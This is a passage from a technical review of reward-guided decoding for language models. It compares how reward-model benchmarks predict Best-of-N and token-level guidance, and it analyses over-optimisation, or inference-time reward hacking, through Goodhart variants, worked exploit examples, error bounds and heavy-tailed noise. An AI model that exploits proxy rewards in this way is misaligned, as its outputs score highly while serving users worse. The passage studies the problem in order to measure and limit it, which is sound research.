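On GSM8K, the lift grows with every step up in parameters, which looks like a size effect, but on MATH the 3B reward model achieves nearly twice the lift of the 7B one. That 20-point gap is more than three times its combined error. The two models are level on GSM8K, and on MMLU the gap between them is about as large as its error.

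Size, backbone and training data all change from row to row, so the table can't isolate the effect of any of them. The model families may also overlap. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists ArmoRM under a name that gives its backbone as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. If Huang and colleagues used that version, the two best reward models in the table both have Llama backbones, which would explain the results as well as larger size does.

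The OASST row also depends heavily on N. Huang and colleagues plotted accuracy on GSM8K against N for several base models guided by OASST. As N grew, accuracy first rose above the unguided level and then fell while the average proxy reward kept rising, which is over-optimisation. OASST would therefore have seemed helpful in an experiment that stopped at a small N but harmful in one that tested only 8,192. It probably could not have helped Phi-3-Mini much in any case, because even Huang and colleagues' more cautious selection rule, tuned for the task, gained only 0.9 ± 0.9% on GSM8K with OASST.

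Separating the effect of the backbone from that of the data requires training reward models specifically to compare them. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models with shared code, varying the backbone, the preference data and the training settings. They measured accuracy on their own benchmark. In most of its six domains, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones. The scores below are for the best reward model with each backbone, all trained on the same combined data.

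| Backbone | Average | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pre-trained only | 64.9 | 61.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.2 | 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 72.2 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1 | 69.9 |

The first three backbones are the same pre-trained network at different stages or with different later training, yet their averages span eight points. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters adds only three or four. In mathematics, the 7B Qwen reward model beats both 70B ones, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the strength of Qwen's instruction-tuned models in that subject. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues) likewise found that a better backbone improved reward-model performance by up to 14% over the most common choice. Within a domain, preference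 data can matter even more than the backbone. With Tulu 3 8B SFT as the backbone, switching from the Tulu preference data to the Skywork set lowered the factuality score from 74.3 to 62.9 and raised the score for staying on topic from 71.3 to 93.7.

These are benchmark scores, so they explain why changing the family might alter guidance, but they don't show that it does. They also suggest that size, which the comparisons in the previous section varied, is one of the less important properties of a reward model.

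### Skywork and UltraRM: is the reward model or the decoder at fault?

When guidance stops working after a change of reward model, the new reward model may not be the cause. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. (This is a different team from the one behind Energy-Based Decoding.) The paper is mainly about reshaping rewards before decoding, but an appendix examines why ordinary controlled decoding failed with one of its base models, Llama3-8B-Instruct.

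Wang, Lin and colleagues trained the value function for controlled decoding on 10,000 prompts from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The base model wrote ten responses to each prompt, and the Skywork-Llama reward model scored them. Guided responses to 1,000 test prompts then scored worse than unguided ones, and the score dropped quickly as guidance became stronger. When they rescored the same training responses with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and trained a new value function with the same architecture, the collapse disappeared. But the best setting raised the average reward by only 0.06, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that annotators would pick the guided response 51.5% of the time. Doubling the training data for the UltraRM value function did not help, nor did trying other learning rates and architectures.

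Skywork can guide this base model when used with a different decoding method, so these results alone don't show that it is a bad guide or that UltraRM is a useless one. Wang, Lin and colleagues also used the same Skywork model with ARGS, the method of Khanov and colleagues, which applies the reward model directly to each candidate token. On the same dataset and with the same base model, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.24 to 1.87. Controlled decoding can also work with other models. With Qwen3-8B as the base model and a Skywork reward model built on Qwen3, it raised the reward from 2.76 to 3.09.

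The problem is therefore most likely the value function learned for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that the test prompts led this model to write responses unlike those in the training data, so the value function's predictions didn't generalise to them. That would explain why more data of the same kind made no difference. They could check this by comparing predicted values with the actual rewards for finished responses on held-out prompts.

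The reward model that guided the decoding also computed all of these rewards, so ARGS succeeded here only in proxy reward. Controlled decoding failed to raise even the proxy reward, so its failure was not over-optimisation. The reward models used with ARGS always came from the same family as the base model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the families differ.

The same paper shows how much can change when one reward model replaces another. Wang, Lin and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write ten responses to each of 300 prompts, then ranked the responses with three reward models.

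| Reward models compared | Pairs ordered differently | Same response ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen | 40.3% | 19.7% |
| UltraRM and Skywork-Llama | 31.0% | 35.7% |

With these reward models, Best-of-10 would return a different response on roughly two thirds to four fifths of prompts after a swap, compared with 90% for two random rankings. Quality needn't change as much, because several of the ten responses may be about equally good. The paper also reports results from guiding with one reward model and scoring with another, which is the right kind of test. But it compares reshaped rewards with ordinary ones and leaves out unguided output, so we can't tell how much of the original gain survives.

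### Policy accuracy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of preference pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) notes that it was still unclear whether this accuracy predicts performance. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this for token-level guidance and concluded that accuracy predicts very little.

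Their setting is personalisation, where each user has their own preferences. They keep one base model for everyone and guide it with a reward model adapted to the user. For a held-out pair of responses, reward-model accuracy counts how often the reward model gives the user's preferred response the higher score. Policy accuracy counts how often the decoder's whole scoring function does so:

s(x, y) = Σₜ [ ln p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) + λ · r(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ]

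This is the ARGS token score summed over the response, with λ as the guidance strength. Unlike ordinary accuracy, policy accuracy accounts for the base model's probabilities and the reward model's scores for unfinished text. It still only ranks existing responses, so the decoder doesn't generate any text.

Rezk and colleagues compared personalised reward models with "global" ones, which are trained on all users. For TLDR, one of their datasets, which contains summaries with simple style preferences, they built reward models on a network of 135 million parameters and paired them with base models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows the results with the smallest base model, in order of reward-model accuracy.

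| Reward model | Reward-model accuracy (%) | Policy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MPU-Avg | 77.8 | 52.9 |
| MPU | 76.8 | 50.0 |
| Global | 73.7 | 58.8 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 59.8 |
| PReF | 65.3 | 46.7 |
| GenARM (global) | 53.7 | 53.1 |
| Global, second version | 38.7 | 53.1 |

Rezk and colleagues summarise the relationship with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs of methods that both measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.31 with the smallest base model, 0.08 with the middle one and 0.09 with the largest. At 0.08, the more accurate of two reward models also has the higher policy accuracy 54% of the time. Much of the agreement comes from LoRE, which leads on both measures. Without LoRE, the averages in the table put ten pairs of methods in the same order and eleven in opposite orders.

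But eight methods are too few to settle the matter. With so few, Kendall's τ has a standard error of nearly 0.3 when there is no true association, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate one. The comparison with the unguided base model is also flawed, because Rezk and colleagues averaged the base model's log-probabilities over the length of the response but summed the terms of the guided score. A sum of log-probabilities penalises long responses. The base model's policy accuracy of 62% is higher than that of every method in the table except LoRE, so most reward models appear to make the ranking worse, but some of this apparent damage may come from response length.

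On PRISM, a more varied set of conversations, τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.29. Rezk and colleagues highlight VPL, which they say had the highest policy accuracy although its reward-model accuracy was 9.5 points below the global model's. Its policy accuracy was one or two points above the global model's with the two smaller base models, but slightly below it with the two larger ones. These results come from one pair of responses for each of 139 users, so each score has a standard error of about four points. The global model's reward-model accuracy was 77.9% on those 139 pairs, but 64.5% on the full test set.

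Their third dataset, Pref-LaMP, gives more direct evidence because it lets them grade what the decoder writes. It pairs the abstracts of research papers with their original titles. The guided model writes a title for each abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures its word overlap with the original. With a 7B base model, the global reward model and LoRE gave almost the same ROUGE-1, 45.96 and 45.97, although their reward-model accuracies were 85% and 66%. Without guidance, the score was 45.46.

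Rezk and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy is unrelated to output quality. Another explanation is that the reward hardly affected the output. The global reward model, LoRE and MPU-Avg gave scores within 0.05 of one another with each of the four base models, which would be unlikely if they had led the decoder to write different titles. If λ was too small for the reward to change many tokens, even a perfect reward model would have made little difference.

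The second version of the global reward model is a better test because it clearly changed the titles. Its reward-model accuracy was 85% and its policy accuracy was 78%, the highest of any reward model, yet ROUGE-1 fell to 38.9. The reward model scored the guided title higher than the unguided one in 84% of cases. ROUGE-1 is an imperfect measure of quality too, since a good title can use different words from the author's. Still, a loss of more than six points suggests that high ranking accuracy is not enough for token-level guidance. Adding examples of the user's past choices to the prompt, with no reward model, raised ROUGE-1 to 48.9.

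### Benchmarks that do predict Best-of-N

For Best-of-N, however, the evidence suggests that benchmark scores do predict the gains. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets covering mathematics, code, factual questions, reasoning and instruction-following. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the best response. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses they selected. Scores in the benchmark's mathematics domain predicted results on mathematics and code especially well. *RM-Bench* (2024), which used a different benchmark and base model, also reports that reward models with higher scores gave larger Best-of-N gains on MATH and HumanEval.

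The two decoders use the reward model differently, which probably explains much of the contrast with Rezk and colleagues. Best-of-N uses it to rank complete responses, which is what a benchmark measures. ARGS needs scores for unfinished responses and adds them to log-probabilities, so it depends on two properties of the reward model that the benchmark doesn't test. Some personalised benchmarks may predict even Best-of-N results poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own scores correlate much better with Best-of-N and reinforcement-learning results than those of other benchmarks do.

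The correlation of 0.87 over 113 reward models also depends on how varied the models are. Malik and colleagues deliberately included a wide range of scores, and it is easy to separate a good reward model from a terrible one. A developer normally chooses among good ones, whose scores vary less. With a correlation of 0.87, the spread of results around the trend line is about half the overall spread. If the line is straight and the spread around it is constant, the correlation falls to 0.66 among reward models whose benchmark scores vary half as much as in the full set, and to 0.40 among those whose scores vary a quarter as much.

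Results for top reward models suggest that benchmarks are less reliable for comparing them. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between scores on RewardBench 2 and on Frick and colleagues' correctness test across 17 reward models they had trained themselves. But the two benchmarks rank two well-known public reward models in opposite orders. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores higher than Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2 (75.8 vs. 73.1) but lower on the correctness test (56% vs. 61%).

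Frick and colleagues studied nine strong reward models, though they used them for training instead of guided decoding. They used each reward model to pick the better responses from samples by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained a copy of Llama on those picks with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models. Four of the nine copies scored no higher than the original Llama. One of these was trained with Nemotron, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and another with the 20B version of InternLM2, whose 7B version produced a clearly better model.

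Scores on the original RewardBench, an older and widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with these human ratings. Frick and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy on pairs judged by people, which had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and they chose this measure after comparing many. They also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the ratings better than its average score did. This is plausible for guidance too, since a decoder can exploit a weakness in one category even if the reward model is strong in the others.

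Malik and colleagues found another limit when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Reward models from the same line as the model being trained gave similarly good results if their benchmark scores were between about 50 and 68. Some of the highest-scoring reward models came from a different line and did much worse, although they still worked well for Best-of-16. This may be because PPO changes the model's outputs much more than choosing among 16 responses does. If so, a mismatch that is harmless at N = 16 could become harmful at N = 8,192, but Malik and colleagues didn't test such large values.

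### Why equally accurate reward models can guide differently

Accuracy weights every pair of responses equally, but Best-of-N depends almost entirely on the order of the best-scoring ones. Suppose two reward models both score every response in the better half of a base model's responses above every response in the worse half. One orders the better half correctly and the worse half randomly, and the other does the opposite. A quarter of random pairs fall within the randomly ordered half, and half of those are ranked incorrectly, so both reward models have an accuracy of 87.5%.

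With the first reward model, Best-of-16 returns a response that is on average better than 94% of the base model's output, and with N = 8,192 it returns one near the very top. With the second, selection amounts to choosing at random from the better half, so the response is on average better than 75% of the base model's output, however large N becomes. The second reward model doesn't cause over-optimisation. A reward model would cause it by giving very high scores to a few terrible responses, but these would barely change its accuracy, because one such response in every 5,000 affects only 0.04% of pairs.

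The scale of the scores can also matter. Doubling every score doesn't change a reward model's accuracy or the response Best-of-N selects, but in token-level guidance it has the same effect as doubling the guidance strength. In the earlier example of a dull response and a better one, tilting at β = 1 raised the better response's probability from 10% to 23%. An equally accurate reward model that put it three points ahead instead of one would raise it to 69%. If both were compared at the same β, the second reward model could appear to guide better or to cause over-optimisation, when only the units differ. To compare reward models fairly, an experimenter can tune the strength for each one or standardise the scores, as Energy-Based Decoding does.

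Finally, a reward model may be accurate on the benchmark's responses but much less accurate on the base model's. Benchmarks often pair responses from different models, or create the worse response by asking a model to make a mistake. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with factual errors that language models made naturally than with errors made on request. Rezk and colleagues abandoned an early version of Pref-LaMP because a simple classifier could identify the rejected titles by traces of machine writing. A reward model could score well on such pairs without learning anything about what users prefer.

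Best-of-N is harder in this respect, because all the candidates come from one model and often differ only slightly. Frick and colleagues built their correctness test from such candidates, with 32 responses per prompt. On pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, where guessing would give 50%, ArmoRM was right 61% of the time overall and 54% of the time on programming tasks. Nemotron scored 49% on programming, while Llama-3-OffsetBias, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 74%.

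Reward models also tend to favour text from their own backbone's family. Malik and colleagues showed this by having reward models with different backbones rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. This bias can inflate or depress a benchmark score when the paired responses come from different models. In Best-of-N it should matter less, because a bonus that every candidate receives cancels out. The bias could still influence the choice if it favours a stylistic habit that only some candidates show.

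A developer can avoid most of these problems by testing the reward model on the base model's own responses, with the intended decoder and at the intended strength. For Best-of-N, Frick and colleagues do this by plotting the accuracy of the selected response against the number of candidates, up to 32. On programming tasks, many of the curves rise and then fall, so some over-optimisation is visible even with 32 or fewer candidates. A reward model whose curve is still rising at 32 could fail at 8,192, and checking this requires thousands of responses per prompt with verifiable answers.

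## Why would searching harder find the reward model's mistakes?

The kind of mistakes a reward model makes determines whether a Best-of-N curve that is still rising at N = 32 will fall later. Random noise in the scores makes extra samples less useful, but they still help. If the reward model scores a few bad responses above everything else, extra samples eventually do harm, even if it scores the rest accurately.

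### Goodhart's law and the winner's curse

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original version, that a statistical regularity usually breaks down when someone puts pressure on it to control something. In reward-guided decoding, the regularity is that responses with a higher proxy reward tend to be better, and the pressure is selecting responses by that reward.

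Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare Best-of-N to an auction. When nobody knows exactly what an item is worth, the highest bidder has usually overestimated its value and pays too much, which economists call the winner's curse. Best-of-N also picks the highest of several estimates. Suppose all of a base model's responses are equally good, and each score differs from the true reward by a random error with standard deviation 1. The errors average zero over all responses, but the top score out of 16 is too high by 1.8 on average, and the top score out of 1,000 by 3.2.

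The user loses nothing in this case, because every response was equally good. The winner's curse explains why the selected response's score is too high, but it doesn't imply that more selection lowers the true reward.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.
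- Extremal: selection reaches unusual cases in which the ordinary relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't improve the goal, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything.
- Adversarial: other people exploit the proxy for their own purposes. In the traditional and possibly untrue example, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

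Best-of-N only selects among responses the base model would write anyway, so the regressional and extremal variants matter most. Token-level guidance intervenes while the base model is writing, so the causal variant might matter too. For instance, the decoder could insert confident phrases that raise the score without improving the advice.

### Noise that has nothing to do with quality

In the regressional case, the proxy reward is r = t + e, where t is the true reward and e is the error. If t and e are independent and Gaussian (follow a bell curve), each with a mean of zero, we can calculate exactly the average true reward of responses with a given score r.

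Choose a number κ so that t − κr is uncorrelated with r:

Cov(t − κr, r) = Var(t) − κ · [ Var(t) + Var(e) ] = 0, so κ = Var(t) / [ Var(t) + Var(e) ]

Uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent, provided they are jointly Gaussian, as these are. So t − κr averages zero whatever the value of r, and

E[ t | r ] = κ · r

The shrinkage factor κ lies between 0 and 1. Best-of-N selects responses using only r, so a response's selection gives no information about its true reward beyond its score. The selected response's average true reward is therefore κ times its average proxy reward. The table shows the results when t and e both have variance 1, so κ is one half.

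| N | Proxy reward of selected response | Its true reward | True reward with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 8,192 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

The overestimate keeps growing with more samples, but so does the true reward. Noise makes selection less efficient, so this reward model needs about 100 samples to do as well as a perfect one does with 16, but it never makes selecting from more samples harmful. This holds even though the reward model is only moderately accurate, ranking 75% of random pairs correctly and having a correlation of 0.71 with the true reward.

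*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. Here the correction is to multiply every score by κ. This corrects the quality estimates but doesn't change which response scores highest, so Best-of-N returns the same one. The correction can change the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one response scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 1. Multiplying the first score by one quarter and the second by one half gives estimates of 0.75 and 1, so the second response has the higher expected quality.

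With the reward-tilted distribution, the noise has a different cost. Its weights split into two factors:

exp(β · r) = exp(β · t) · exp(β · e)

Since t and e are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of t. The true reward at a given β is therefore the same as with a perfect reward model, but the divergence from the base model is larger. With both variances at 1, guidance at β = 2 raises the true reward by 2 and produces a divergence of 4 nats, half of which comes from selecting for error.

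This case also clarifies a result in Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They start from the fact that the gain from tilting equals a covariance under the base model:

gain in true reward = Cov( t, exp(β · r) / Z )

The proof writes the tilted average of t as the base model's average of t · exp(β · r) / Z, where exp(β · r) / Z has a mean of 1 under the base model. From this they derive an exact expression for how much true reward a developer loses by tilting with the proxy instead of the true reward. They conclude that the loss grows with the size of the error and the strength of guidance. But if the error is independent of the true reward, their expression gives zero loss at every β for which the averages are finite, however large the error is. The loss comes from errors that depend on the true reward, above all from high scores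 for bad responses.

### A proxy that fails on rare responses

In the extremal case, the reward model may be accurate on ordinary responses and badly wrong on unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A simplified model may fit the observed range well but go wrong outside it, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship may change past some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle. A reward model learns from comparisons that contain few very unusual responses, whereas Best-of-N with N = 1,000 picks the highest-scoring of a thousand responses.

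An invented example makes it possible to calculate the whole curve. Suppose that for ordinary responses the proxy reward equals the true reward, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A small share ε of responses are exploits, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. Best-of-N returns an exploit whenever the N samples contain one. The chance that they contain none is (1 − ε)^N, and in that case the best of the N ordinary responses has an average true reward of N/(N+1). The average true reward is therefore

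(1 − ε)^N · N/(N+1)

| N | True reward, ε = 0.001 | Proxy reward, ε = 0.001 | True reward, ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 31 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 8,192 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.44 |

With one exploit in a thousand samples (ε = 0.001), the true reward peaks near N = 31, and beyond about N = 700 guidance does worse than no guidance. Making exploits ten times rarer moves the peak only to about N = 100. The loss is roughly 1/N from having too few samples plus εN from exploits, and this sum is smallest at N = 1/√ε. The true reward there is about 1 − 2√ε, so exploits must be four times rarer to halve the loss.

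By the usual measures, this reward model is far better than the noisy one. With ε = 0.001, it ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, and its correlation with the true reward is 0.98. Yet the noisy reward model improves output at every N, while this one selects almost only worthless responses once N is large enough.

*Embedded Agency* points out that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply, often with little or no warning. In the example, a developer who tested N = 1, 10 and 31 would see steady improvement. The only sign of trouble would be worthless responses on 1% of prompts at N = 10 and 3% at N = 31.

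Best-of-N would select the exploits just as often if they scored 1.01 instead of 2. The reward-tilted distribution, however, depends strongly on how far the exploits outscore other responses. When exploits score 2 and make up one response in a thousand, they account for half of the output at β = 5.2. If they scored 4, they would reach half at β = 2.0.

Real reward models probably don't fail equally often on every prompt. If only one prompt in ten had exploits, even unlimited selection would reduce the true reward to 0 only on those prompts, and the average would fall to 0.9 instead of 0. The average can therefore stay high even when selection fails completely on some prompts.

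### How large can the loss be?

Without a made-up distribution of errors, theory can only bound the loss. Huang and colleagues bound how far Best-of-N falls short of a comparison policy, which is any other way of choosing responses to the same prompt. They assume that true and proxy reward both lie between 0 and some maximum R. They measure the reward model's error by δ², the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the base model's responses. Apart from a constant factor,

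shortfall ≤ R · C · ln(R/δ) / N + √( N · δ² )

The first term accounts for having too few samples. C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how many times more likely a response is under the comparison policy than under the base model, averaged over the comparison policy's responses. If the comparison policy draws only from the best 1% of the base model's responses, C is 100, and it takes about 100 samples from the base model to get one such response. The term falls as 1/N, and the bound applies only when N exceeds a constant times C · ln(R/δ).

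The second term accounts for the harm caused by the reward model's errors. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as before, so it can raise the average squared error from δ² to at most N · δ². The average size of the error is never more than the square root of the average squared error, so it is at most √(N · δ²).

The two terms balance when N is roughly proportional to (R · C/δ)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. By this formula, cutting the mean squared error to a tenth lets N grow only 2.2-fold. Similarly, making exploits ten times rarer in the worked example increased the best N 3.2-fold.

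The bound can be very pessimistic, though. In the example with ε = 0.001, the mean squared error is 0.004, because one response in a thousand has an error of 2. At N = 31, the error term is 0.35, while exploits reduce the true reward by only about 0.03. Squaring gives a lot of weight to a few large errors, even though Best-of-N rarely samples them when N = 31.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the error term can't be improved in general. For any N above a constant and any δ up to 1/4, some combination of base model, reward model and true reward makes Best-of-N fall short by about √(N · δ²), up to logarithmic factors, even though coverage is good. For example, a reward model might overrate the top-scoring 1/N of responses by √N · δ and score all others correctly. Its mean squared error is (1/N) · N · δ² = δ², as required, but for large N, Best-of-N picks an overrated response about 63%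 of the time.

This is a worst-case result, and the bad case can differ for each N. It doesn't imply that every imperfect reward model does more harm as N increases, and the Gaussian example shows that some don't. The loss also can't grow forever, because true reward is bounded. Once N exceeds R²/δ², the error term is larger than the reward scale and gives no information.

Some of the loss is unavoidable with any decoder. Huang and colleagues show that every method that relies on an imperfect reward model can lose at least ¼ · √(C · δ²) in some case. Best-of-N can do worse than this limit. For any N the developer picks, its loss is on the order of δ^(2/3) in some case with good coverage. For δ = 0.01, that is 0.046 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. They also give an algorithm that reaches the limit.

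Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a bound that doesn't grow with N at all. They first replace both rewards with percentiles under the base model. This removes a weakness of δ², which would count a reward model as inaccurate for using a different scale even if it ranked every response correctly. Their bound then uses the largest error on any response instead of the average error:

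shortfall ≤ E · ( √A + √B ) + 2 · √( ½ · ln( 1 + (A − 1)/N ) )

Here E is the largest error. A is one divided by the base model's probability of producing a response with the highest proxy reward, and B is the same quantity for a response with the highest true reward.

This is consistent with the bound of Huang and colleagues, because both are upper limits, and a constant upper limit is compatible with a falling true reward. In the worked example, A is 1,000 and E is nearly 1, so the first term is at least 31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bound can't rule out the collapse. The bound is informative only if the reward model has no large error anywhere, including on responses too rare for anyone to have checked.

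### At most one turning point

If the true reward starts to fall as guidance gets stronger, could it recover later? Khalaf and colleagues argue that the curve has at most one turning point. Let u be the percentile of a response's proxy reward among the base model's responses, and let t(u) be the average true reward at that percentile. The best of N samples has density N · u^(N−1), so the average true reward under Best-of-N is

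f(N) = ∫ t(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1

If we treat N as continuous, the slope of f is the average of t(u) · (1/N + ln u) over selected responses. The factor in brackets is negative for low percentiles and positive for high ones, so increasing N shifts weight from low-percentile responses to high-percentile ones.

Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose that t(u) is 0 for the lower-scoring half of responses, 1 from there up to the 99th percentile, and 0 in the top 1%, except for the top 0.01%, where it is 1. Then f turns twice, rising from 0.49 at N = 1 to 0.90 at N = 10, falling to 0.10 at N = 1,000, and rising again to 1.00 at N = 100,000.

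The theorem does hold for Best-of-N if t(u) itself has at most one turning point. This is because, as N increases, f crosses any given level no more often than t(u) does as u increases, a general property of this kind of average that Khalaf and colleagues use in their proof. If t(u) rises and then falls, it crosses each level at most twice, first upwards and then downwards, so f can't fall and then rise again. The worked example meets this condition because true reward rises with the score until it drops to zero for the exploits.

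There are then four possible regimes, which Khalaf and colleagues identify from the slope of t(u) at the two ends of the proxy scale.

| Regime | True reward as guidance gets stronger | Slope of t(u) at the bottom | Slope of t(u) at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises throughout | positive or zero | positive or zero |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | positive | negative |
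| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | negative | positive |
| Immediate decline | falls throughout | negative or zero | negative or zero |

The slopes can mislead because N can't be smaller than 1. If true reward rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of the percentiles and then declines steadily to 0, the case counts as reward hacking in the table. But true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.37 between N = 1 and N = 2, so in practice it declines from the start.

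In the reward-hacking regime, the true reward peaks at a guidance strength called the hacking threshold. Beyond it, the proxy reward and the divergence keep rising while the true reward falls. In the worked example with ε = 0.001, the threshold is about N = 31. Khalaf and colleagues call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but this overstates the result, since one of the four regimes is steady improvement, which the Gaussian reward model shows. The theorem limits the curve's possible shapes, but a developer still has to find out which one applies.

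For the reward-tilted distribution, a similar calculation gives a simpler condition. The slope of the average true reward with respect to β is the covariance between true and proxy reward among the guided responses, so increasing β helps as long as that covariance is positive at the current β. A validation set drawn from the base model measures the covariance at β = 0, so it can only be used to tell whether very weak guidance helps.

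### Heavy-tailed errors

Much of the theory on proxy objectives concerns reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. It is still relevant to decoding when the objective is a trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence, because the reward-tilted distribution is the best solution to that trade-off. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that, on a summarisation task and a safety task, Best-of-N with N up to 10,000 came close to the highest proxy reward possible for its divergence. However, two methods with the same proxy reward and divergence can have different true rewards, so a result for one may not apply exactly to the other.

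Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether limiting the divergence is enough to prevent over-optimisation depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small divergence.

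Their proof raises the probability of extremely high scores by a tiny amount. Suppose the chance of an error larger than z is 1/z². An error above a million then occurs once in a trillion responses. Raising that frequency to one in 100,000 increases the average proxy reward by more than 10, yet the divergence is less than 0.0002 nats. Almost all responses stay the same, so the true reward barely changes. A small divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a gain in proxy reward reflects a gain in true reward.

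Best-of-N can't easily produce this policy, because making a response ten million times likelier would require at least ten million samples. A second theorem in the paper is more relevant, because it covers selecting responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which resembles Best-of-N. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the base model's average. This happens because the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors, which are unrelated to quality. Extra selection can therefore be harmful even when the noise is independent, and the reassuring result for Gaussian noise depends on its thin tail.

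With independent errors of this kind, extreme selection is neither better nor worse than no selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the proxy is useless for the true goal, and distinguish it from the strong form, in which over-optimising is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal.

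Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of two real reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 short responses written by Llama 7B-chat. The researchers then searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence was so improbable that using it for 1% of the output would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Both results suggest light tails, though the sample is too small to show much about responses rarer than one in 16,000.

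But light tails don't make a reward model safe. No score in the worked example is higher than 2, so the error has no heavy tail, and the true reward still collapses. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward can grow without limit when the error is light-tailed, but the proof also assumes that the true reward is unbounded and independent of the error. Weaker assumptions might be enough, but Kwa and colleagues say independence seems not to hold in practice. It fails in the worked example, where all the errors are on worthless responses.

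### Can any proxy be safe?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. This requirement is very strict when a policy can be any probability distribution over responses. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2. The proxy ranks them correctly but is still hackable. A policy that picks the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time has an expected reward of 1.2 on both measures. Switching to the middle response every time raises the expected proxy reward to 1.5 and lowers the expected true reward to 1.

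Best-of-N would never make this switch. It follows a single path from the base model towards the highest-scoring responses, and true reward rises all along that path if the proxy ranks every response correctly. We can therefore infer little about whether a particular decoder will go wrong from the fact that almost every proxy is hackable in this sense.

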